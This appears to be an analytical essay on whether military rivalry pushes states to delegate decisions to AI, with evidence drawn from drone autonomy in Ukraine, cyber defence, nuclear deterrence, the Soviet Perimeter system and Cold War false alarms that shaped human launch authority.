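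Purchases suggest the guidance later proved useful. Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. In the three months to September 2026, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) that AI guided most of the strikes.

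### What Ukraine automated, and why

Jamming was the main reason for automating drones' navigation and final approach. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes long-range Ukrainian drones that can navigate without satellite signals by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images. For shorter attacks, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot selected a car, waited for the drone to lock on and let go of the controls. The drone can fly the last 500 metres by itself. If the link fails, the pilot can't steer, and the drone will probably miss unless the software finishes the attack. This is a narrow kind of delegation, because the pilot has already chosen the target.

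Some ways of beating jamming also left people in control. A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot connected all the way to the target, though it makes the drone heavier and slower. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies put more effort into cable-guided drones when machine vision disappointed them. Russia's guided bombs became much more accurate again in 2026. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) attribute this to better satellite navigation equipment.

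A shortage of soldiers explains other changes. Russia has far more people to draw on, and Ukrainian commanders told CSIS that their central aim was to get their troops out of direct combat. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. Operators controlled all the machines remotely, so Ukraine kept its soldiers off that battlefield without handing their decisions to AI. Two years later, a brigade tried out AI navigation for a ground robot on a combat mission, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). AI also saves labour behind the front. Soldiers can learn to use some self-guiding drones in half an hour to a day, and CSIS reports that software has replaced 99 per cent of the human work in extracting intelligence from recorded speech and text.

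Speed matters most in air defence and in sorting information. Varenikova (2026) reported that Ukrainian interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026. Avengers, a Ukrainian system, scans drone video and flags about 12,000 possible targets a week, far more than analysts could find by eye. Soldiers still decide which to strike.

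CSIS and Kostiuk and colleagues both found that people still decided whether to attack, but this is becoming less true. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone, seen in May 2025, that reportedly chose its own targets and needed no approval to strike. Kryzhanivska reports that by December 2026 several Russian designs could find, select and hit targets without an operator. Ukraine's Hornet drones can also find and attack targets on their own, and Trench Art describes them searching for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front. At that distance an operator may decide only which road to search and what kind of vehicle to hit.

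This is the best evidence so far that rivalry can push armies to delegate. Under pressure, both sides moved toward delegation within about three years, and each could see its drones missing when it did not delegate. The pressure grew as drones flew farther, because a longer radio link is harder to protect. Dependence on foreign companies may have added to the pressure. SpaceX cut off Russian users of its Starlink satellite service in February 2026, which reduced Russia's ability to hit distant supply routes, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. In November, new limits on the related Starshield service reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that relied on it to fail.

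Jamming has pushed both armies to automate drone steering and, increasingly, the choice of individual targets. But it gives them little reason to put software in charge of a brigade, because headquarters have cables and other protected links. President Zelenskyy has nevertheless warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

The advantages have also been temporary. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles over five days in February 2026, after a year of Russian gains. Yet Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* describes research which found that only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones were getting past Russian air defences to their targets. Good guidance does not help drones that are shot down on the way. The researchers think that better reconnaissance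 and a different mix of weapons could raise the rate again.

### What lasts, and what other countries copy

Armies can forget even clear lessons. German crews in the Spanish Civil War found that their 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun was excellent against tanks, but an army review in 1937 dismissed it as an anti-tank weapon. German troops had to improvise with it again when they met heavily armoured tanks in France in 1940.

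Kaushal argues in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russia has built lessons about reconnaissance and targeting into its institutions, and that these will help its future forces more than any specific weapon. He also thinks that in a war with NATO, Russia would have reasons to favour more expensive weapons that are better at getting through air defences. A state that copied only Russia's cheap drones could therefore be poorly prepared for a different kind of war. Kostiuk and colleagues give a similar warning, since drones became so important in Ukraine partly because neither side controlled the air.

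Even buying equipment has been slow. By June 2026, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones it had ordered under a programme meant to supply them in large numbers. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that Ukraine has offered its AI targeting technology to Britain. The analyst Kasapoglu argues that NATO countries also need better data systems and institutions that can adapt, which they can't simply order from a factory. An army could install Ukraine's software but still lack the daily contact between engineers and soldiers that keeps it accurate.

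Russia's partners have had more direct access to its experience. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchanging battlefield lessons, components and designs. The paper calls it "close to certain" that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up the development and spread of military AI. But it describes any resulting increase in the risk of war between great powers as uncertain and "possibly modest", partly because cheap drones may favour defenders. Much of the current spending on autonomous weapons may also have little to do with any particular war, according to the paper.

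The first of those claims seems right, so countries at peace can learn from countries at war. The lessons are fairly specific, however. The war in Ukraine shows that a drone should be able to finish its attack when it loses the link to its operator, but this is very little help in deciding whether a general staff should let AI plan a campaign.

### Rivals in contact every day

Cyber operations and espionage are the main exception to weak feedback in peacetime. Governments constantly break into one another's networks, and American strategists speak of "persistent engagement" because the contest has no clear beginning or end. An agency that writes a poor phishing email or leaves a server unprotected may learn of the mistake within hours.

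Even so, defenders learn mainly from the attacks they discover. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and about nine months passed before anyone noticed. During that time, the American agencies the Russians had penetrated would have judged their defences adequate. The penalties are also milder than in war, since a state can lose many secrets and survive.

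AI has made cyberattacks faster. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Newsweek reported in December that the FBI had warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. If an attacker can move through a network in seconds, a defender who waits for a person to approve each response will be too late. This was already true before modern AI, in 2017, when the Russian malware NotPetya brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds.

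Cyber defenders stopped reviewing some decisions long ago. Security software quarantines files, blocks connections and isolates infected computers without human approval. Most of these steps are easy to reverse, so a mistake usually sets someone back about an hour. But some mistakes do far more damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

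Neither warning shows that defenders have gone further in response to AI. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Much of that practice is installing updates and protecting passwords, which an organisation can do in advance with people fully in charge.

Retaliation is different because it requires judging who attacked and what the response might provoke. When the United States wanted to act faster in cyberspace in 2018, President Trump reportedly let the defence secretary approve some operations that had previously needed White House approval. The government gained speed by passing the decision to a less senior person, who could still refuse.

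## How nuclear deterrence weakens the penalty for falling behind

A country that keeps people in charge of its forces may fight worse than a rival that delegates to AI, but if it has nuclear weapons, the rival could still lose several cities in conquering it. That threat depends on a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter argued in his late-1950s essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", because an enemy might destroy a country's bombs in a first attack.

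States protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the policy analysts Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy explain that the United States keeps nuclear weapons in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers, so an attacker would have to destroy all three at once. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks.

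### Why further advantages add little

A state that can retaliate with nuclear missiles gains little safety from matching its rival's newest weapons. HMS *Dreadnought* outclassed older battleships because battleships had to fight one another, but missiles don't have to fight other missiles, as Waltz pointed out in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). An old missile can still destroy a city after a rival has built a better one, provided it survives long enough for someone to launch it.

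Nuclear deterrence also limits what a rival can safely gain with stronger conventional forces. Britain was right to fight Germany in 1939 even though the war left it poorer, because giving in would have been worse. Jervis argues in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that no country could say the same after an all-out nuclear war, since any concession that avoided the war would have been better. A small war might also become nuclear even if neither side wanted it to. An army that could easily win a local battle therefore can't safely use its advantage to take something the defender cares about deeply.

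If Waltz and Jervis are right, a secure second-strike capability would protect any declining state that has one, contrary to the premise that nothing can. Such a state could lag badly in AI, keep human officers in charge of its whole army and still be too dangerous to conquer.

### An illustrative calculation

Let G be what an attacker gains by conquering a nuclear-armed state, w its chance of winning, L what it loses if the victim retaliates, and r the chance of retaliation. The attack is worthwhile only if

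wG > rL.

Suppose, for illustration, that conquest is worth $2 trillion and retaliation would destroy five cities of a million people each. At $10 million a life, close to the value American regulators use, the loss from retaliation, L, is $50 trillion. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of winning should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below 2 per cent. If AI commanders raise the attacker's chance of winning to 90 per cent, that limit rises only to 3.6 per cent.

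Few leaders would weigh the loss of their cities against a possible gain, and most would probably be more cautious than such a calculation implies. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote that leaders would recognize in advance that bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was a "catastrophic blunder" (quoted in Boyd 2016).

AI would matter much more if it lowered r. Suppose the defender has 100 launchers, any one of which could destroy the five cities, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one launcher survives is still 63 per cent. To get that chance below 3.6 per cent, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.96 per cent against each launcher. Assuming independence favours the defender, since one breakthrough in detection could expose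 all the launchers together.

### What nuclear weapons have prevented

Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success in coercing it on matters it cares about. Most of North Korea's tanks and aircraft are decades old. Waltz argues in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* (The National Interest) that no state can build a conventional defence against the United States, so only nuclear weapons can dissuade it from attacking. The United States attacked Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026, and neither had nuclear weapons. However, North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, more than fifty years after the Korean War ended. Until then it had relied on its alliance with China and on artillery within range of Seoul, so nuclear weapons can't fully explain its survival.

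Nuclear states have lost limited wars without being invaded as a result, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. States without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the country's survival is not at stake, so a state that lagged in AI could lose more of these limited conflicts.

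Two nuclear powers can fight each other too. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May India fired missiles at what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and over the next four days the two countries fought with aircraft, drones and artillery, and fired at each other's air bases. India lost some aircraft, and dozens of people died. The fighting stopped on 10 May, and neither side had tried to conquer the other.

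This pattern fits the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If both sides believe that a war is unlikely to become nuclear, they have less reason to avoid a conventional one. Charles Glaser, in a retrospective on Jervis's work that Gavin introduces in *Book Review Roundtable*, cautions that the paradox doesn't mean nuclear weapons make conventional war more likely than it would be without them. The chance of escalation is also never zero, which gives both sides a reason to stop early.

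Short exchanges of missiles and drones give India and Pakistan some reason to automate their air defences. But the side that automated less would probably lose aircraft and prestige, and perhaps a border post, rather than its independence.

### Why the Cold War rivals kept competing

The United States and the Soviet Union each deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, and the United States also tried repeatedly to build missile defences. If a secure second strike made states safe, modest arsenals would have been enough. Jervis blamed the build-up on habits of thought from before nuclear weapons. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, also reject the case for seeking nuclear superiority today.

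Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think nuclear rivals had good reason to compete. They argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors have made it harder to protect an arsenal by hardening or hiding it. Brendan Green and Austin Long found that the United States had been better at locating Soviet nuclear forces during the Cold War than scholars had realised. On this view, rivals compete because they know they could lose the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

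The Soviet Union in the 1980s is the closest precedent for a nuclear power that lags in AI. In Gavin's roundtable, Long describes how its leaders came to fear for their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because they were so far behind in computing. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the general staff, complained that small children in America played with computers while some offices in his ministry had none. A senior adviser estimated that Soviet land-based missiles could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, when planners thought they needed to hit 200. The country was probably spending 16 to 25 per cent of its output on the military competition, compared with at most 7 or 8 per cent in the United States.

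The United States didn't attack. Strikes on even 80 targets would have been a catastrophe for it, so Soviet planners seem to have set their requirement far higher than deterrence needed. The Soviet arsenal protected the country from invasion, but not from the strain of trying to keep up. Long thinks the fear of losing the competition helped to persuade Mikhail Gorbachev to attempt risky reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

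### Rank and allies

The Soviet breakup also shows that nuclear weapons do little to protect a state's rank. Moscow lost its alliance in eastern Europe and much of its influence elsewhere while it still had thousands of warheads. A nuclear state that fell behind in AI could similarly lose markets, partners and its say in international rules without being invaded.

Allies without nuclear weapons depend on another country's willingness to risk nuclear attack to defend them. Waltz attributes the British and French arsenals largely to doubts that Americans would sacrifice their own cities for Europe. In the calculation above, an attacker that put the chance of retaliation at 1 per cent would go ahead, and it could more easily believe the chance was that low if a third country had to retaliate. Jervis notes that China attacked Vietnam, a Soviet ally, in 1979. But nobody has invaded a NATO member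 in Europe, so a promise of protection can work when troops and treaties support it.

### Whether AI could make retaliation impossible

Nuclear deterrence protects the weaker side only if that side can still retaliate. An attacker with much better AI might find the other side's weapons, break into the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survive a first strike.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, and a modern submarine is very quiet compared with the ocean around it. AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes to pick out signals that people would miss. Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that this would expose a whole fleet, and a single boat may carry as many as 200 warheads. Defenders can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. The interview cites Tom Stefanick's assessment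 that missile submarines are likely to remain reliable for at least twenty years. Still, such protection can weaken for a time. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters.

AI should be more useful against missiles on trucks, because it can search satellite images much faster than analysts can. But the defences are fairly simple, such as netting over roads, dummy vehicles and driving faster. None of them requires advanced AI, so a state that has fallen behind could still use them.

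Missile defence is difficult because warheads travel at about twenty times the speed of sound and an attacker can surround them with decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, and might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years. He is less sure about cyberattacks on command networks. An attacker can't test its malware on the real network without seeming to start a war, but even a short delay in the order to retaliate could give the attacker time to destroy more of its rival's weapons.

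Pimpale (2026) replies in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that these obstacles are mostly financial. By the mid-2030s, automated research and development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for a country with a large lead in AI. That country could afford radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival still paying the old prices couldn't build new missiles fast enough to keep up.

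Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving would be hard to reach and might not be enough. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the price of the interceptor that stops it falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold drop would only make the two prices equal, and decoys are much cheaper than missiles. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for about 49 to 69 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, the companies would also have to cut their spending on building and launching rockets by 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that cut is plausible, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

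Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI could create a dangerous period if it improved faster than a rival could adapt. The rival might not notice, because better software for reading existing satellite data changes nothing that outsiders can see. AI is advancing so quickly that a twenty-year forecast about submarines deserves only limited trust. But an attacker would still have to risk its cities on a system it had never tried. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* discusses Edward Geist's argument that AI may also help states deceive one another, which would make hidden weapons harder to find.

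States can also respond with more weapons. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China is on course to go from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, and that Russia is developing weapons designed to get around missile defences. More worryingly, SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of being left behind may push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, or to plan to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. Rivalry could therefore encourage delegation in the same nuclear forces that allow a state to survive falling behind in AI.

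### Sabotaging the leader

A state that is falling behind could also try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this if a rival comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They describe two advantages it might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy.

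They argue that no great power would wait for a rival to gain such a monopoly. The threatened power would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training of its models, then openly attack its power supplies and cooling systems, and finally perhaps bomb its data centres. Because each side knows this, they say, neither can safely try to gain a monopoly. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

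If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about sabotage, a lagging state has another way to protect itself besides handing decisions to AI. But sabotage protects a state much less reliably than a second strike does. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack has plainly happened, whereas it has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, and it may not know how close that is. Once a model exists, copies of it can survive the loss of a building. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf didn't stop the American campaign. A saboteur would also risk war with a nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors still call the careful integration of AI into military command increasingly essential, so they don't treat sabotage as a reason to do without it.

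### Which states and stakes this protection covers

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they aren't equally safe.

| States | Protection from conquest | How a rival's AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, China | Large or growing arsenals of several kinds | By exposing nearly every weapon at once or blocking the order to fire |
| Britain, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Smaller arsenals | The same way, with fewer weapons to find or shoot down |
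| Allies of nuclear states | A protector's promise | By making the protector less willing to keep its promise |
| Other states | None from nuclear weapons | By making an invasion easier to win |

The United States and China compete hardest over AI, and they are among the countries with the least reason to fear conquest. They could still lose a war over Taiwan or lose influence to each other, and either loss might matter enough to make a government delegate decisions to AI, but it would do so to protect its rank rather than to survive. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no firm promise of protection, so falling behind in AI could threaten its government's survival.

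## Why nuclear powers have kept human launch authority

Nuclear powers have kept human launch authority, the rule that only a person may order the use of nuclear weapons. There is no good evidence that any of them has let a machine give the final order, though engineers could have automated the launch decades ago. Missiles can fly between Russia and the United States in under thirty minutes, and a government that reacts too slowly could lose its leaders and many of its weapons. If rivalry forced states to hand decisions to machines, the decision to launch should have been among the first they handed over.

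### From detection to order

Launching on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute, show how planners wrote this option into the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan, despite critics inside the government.

Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, cite an estimate that an American president would have "at most twelve minutes" to decide. A 1975 RAND study found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. To get them clear before the first warheads land, the president has to decide by about minute 23, and has to start deliberating by minute 11 to have the full twelve minutes.

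| Minutes after the enemy's launch | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket motors | Machines |
| 1–11 | Command posts compare data, confer, and find and brief the president | Officers using computer displays |
| 11–23 | The president chooses a response | The president |
| About 15 | Ground radars pick up the warheads | Machines |
| 23–30 | The order goes out, crews launch, missiles climb away | Officers and machines |

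These times are approximate. A president who waited for the radars to confirm the attack would have about eight minutes left. An attack from submarines near the coast would leave even less time, since their missiles could arrive within minutes of the first warning.

Machines already detect a launch, estimate where the warheads will land and carry the messages. Planners prepare target lists in advance, so the president chooses from a set of options. People judge whether the attack is real, choose the response and carry it out. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, as saying that this process is "not designed to debate the decision".

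The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. A coded lock stops a rogue officer from arming a bomb, but it could also stop a loyal officer after an attack has killed everyone who knew the code. Automatic launch would make retaliation more likely if a first strike killed the leaders, but it could also cause a mistaken nuclear attack if the sensors were wrong.

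### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a launch. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond, and in 1974 they approved work on a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985, according to Brown and Lewis.

Once someone had activated Perimeter, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). If it detected one and then found that its link to the leadership was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker. The bunker crew could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

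On this account, Perimeter still needed someone to activate it and a crew to fire the rockets. The evidence for the crew is decent but not conclusive. The command expert Bruce Blair, who brought Perimeter to wide attention after the Cold War, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the system could launch thousands of warheads "automatically". He identified a Soviet test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet weapons, says that a few officers staffed the bunker and that the Soviet leadership rejected a fully automatic version. Those witnesses had some reason to make their work sound responsible, and only Russian records could settle the matter. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still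 on duty, but outsiders can't check how it works now.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped develop Perimeter, defended it as a safeguard against hasty decisions. A leader who doubted a warning could activate the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning proved true. If Yarynich was right, Moscow used automation so that its leaders would not have to decide in minutes, which is almost the opposite of what would be expected if rivalry forced states to delegate such decisions.

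### The NORAD alarm of 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The same images appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD's forces launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

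During the 1979 NORAD false alarm, a display showed more than 200 submarine missiles. Officers outside NORAD began to doubt it within sixty seconds because they also received data directly from the sensors. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that an emergency conference had ruled the attack false in under six minutes, in a memorandum attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown took the episode as reassurance that people could "override computer mistakes".

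The cause of the false alarm is less clear. Software that simulated an attack during a computer test had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Reporters heard, incorrectly, that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

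The best-known story about that day may combine two false alarms. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in 1996 that a call at three in the morning woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when another call cancelled the alarm. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and linked the alarm to the exercise tape. But the time and the missile counts seem closer to those of a false alarm on 3 June 1980, which began at about 2:25 in the morning and showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

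### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later concluded that the system had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket flames.

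Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because five missiles seemed far too few for an American first strike and the ground radars had detected nothing, as Paul Scharre and Michael Depp recount in War on the Rocks. He was also an engineer who knew how unreliable the new satellites were. Software could easily include a rule about small attacks or missing radar data, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand. Petrov could doubt the warning without having foreseen this particular failure, although by his own later account he was far from certain that it was false.

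Schwartz and Horowitz write that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if Petrov had reported an attack, but this is disputed. Soviet planning relied mainly on absorbing a first strike and retaliating with whatever weapons survived, and other officers would probably have looked for radar confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but calling him "the man who saved the world" probably overstates its effect.

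### Why the decision stayed with people

Warning systems produce so many doubtful signals that even a very reliable machine could start a war. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report to the US Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, about 98 a year. None was an attack on North America. A machine that wrongly confirmed one in a thousand of these would order a nuclear strike about once a decade. To reduce that to once in a thousand years, it could make no more than one mistake in 98,000 cases. Proving that with real alarms alone would take about 3,000 years without an error. Simulations could speed up testing, but nobody knows how closely they resemble a real attack.

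Fear of false alarms is one of several possible explanations for human launch authority, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forces that survive an attack remove the need for speed | States that fear for their forces or leaders automate most | The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and the United States built nothing like it |
| Leaders won't give up control | They delegate only for when they are dead or out of reach | Perimeter fits, but so does President Eisenhower's advance permission to some commanders |
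| A false alarm could be catastrophic | States speed up reversible steps and leave the last one to people | American bomber crews started their engines on a first warning but didn't take off |
| A norm forbids automatic launch | States refuse even when automation would help them | Human control came decades before the public pledges |

The danger of false alarms explains why both superpowers preferred an officer to a machine once the leader was gone. Leaders' wish for control explains only why they kept the decision while they were alive and in contact, though Eisenhower was willing to let officers use nuclear weapons in some emergencies. A norm of human control can't explain Cold War practice, because governments hardly discussed the norm then.

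States could be this cautious because their nuclear forces could survive a first strike, so a government could wait out a doubtful warning and still retaliate. North Korea, whose arsenal and leadership are much more vulnerable, passed a law in 2022 that calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law probably refers to standing orders for officers rather than to an automated system, but it fits the prediction that vulnerable states will delegate more.

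A state that can retaliate later gains little from launching faster, so nuclear weapons may be an easy case for keeping human control. But American officials didn't entirely believe at the time that speed mattered so little. They kept missiles ready to launch within minutes and still left the order to the president, so in this case fear of being too slow did not lead to delegation.

### Proposals for an American dead hand

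Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019, and again later, that the United States needs its own dead hand. They originally proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. They worry that stealthy cruise missiles and very fast manoeuvring missiles could arrive before a president had time to respond. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Lowther and McGiffin aim to deter a nuclear attack on Washington.

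An attack on Washington could kill the country's leaders, but it would not destroy the submarines at sea. The United States could therefore prepare for such an attack by making sure that a surviving successor can reach the forces, even if that takes hours. An AI system would also have no record of nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy might hack it. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back from using AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he still wants only humans to make launch decisions.

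Rivalry could give a state a more aggressive reason to automate, even when speed doesn't matter. An automatic system might make a nuclear threat over a small country more believable by removing the threatening state's chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of Parliament and the public, using a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens any NATO country that intervenes. Automated threats made respondents more willing to back down in some of the tests, but the results were not consistent. A survey also can't reproduce a real crisis, in which a government would ask whether Russia had secretly kept an off switch.

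### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis as well as the order itself.

In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, which notes that this was not a formal agreement. Nover writes in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that it was the first time the two countries had agreed on the point. The commitment is narrow, since China could keep it while letting AI produce everything its leader sees before deciding.

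American law adds a little support for human control. In 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to deny federal money to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress. The defence act of December 2024 instead states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Russia has made no comparable pledge.

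These promises had not become a treaty by late 2026. CNAS (2026) reported in May that the United States and China had held no follow-on talks about AI since their leaders met the previous October. Later that month the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026). In September the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* was still calling for a formal commitment to human control, and for automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) stresses that such agreements would be hard to verify and recommends limits that states impose on themselves. A state has reason to adopt such limits even if it doesn't trust its rivals, because automating its own launch endangers it whatever they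 do.

### AI in early warning

The United States is modernising its nuclear command and warning networks. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) expects AI to improve how these networks process, verify and present information. If software cut the time needed to assess an attack and prepare a briefing from ten minutes to two, the president could have eight more minutes to think. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned in September 2026 that AI was already entering nuclear systems without adequate safeguards.

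Even if the president still has to order a launch, an AI warning system could make that order nearly meaningless, much as an officer can approve targets without really reviewing them. The June 1980 false alarm, which the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig reconstructs in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), shows how this can happen even with simple technology. A faulty chip worth less than 50 cents put random 2s into messages that normally reported zero missiles. Bomber crews started their engines within about two minutes, although the sensors showed no missiles. Twenty-four minutes into the alarm, a Pentagon duty officer called a more senior emergency conference, even though every command post already thought the data were false. When the fault returned three days later, the crews started their engines again.

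Podvig concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", since the officers followed their checklists and gave great weight to a display they had reason to distrust. Hart and Goldwater were more positive, because people had recognised the error and nobody had come close to launching a weapon. Both readings are reasonable. The officers stopped the alarm from becoming dangerous, but they did so by comparing the display with raw data from the satellites and radars. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officer to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

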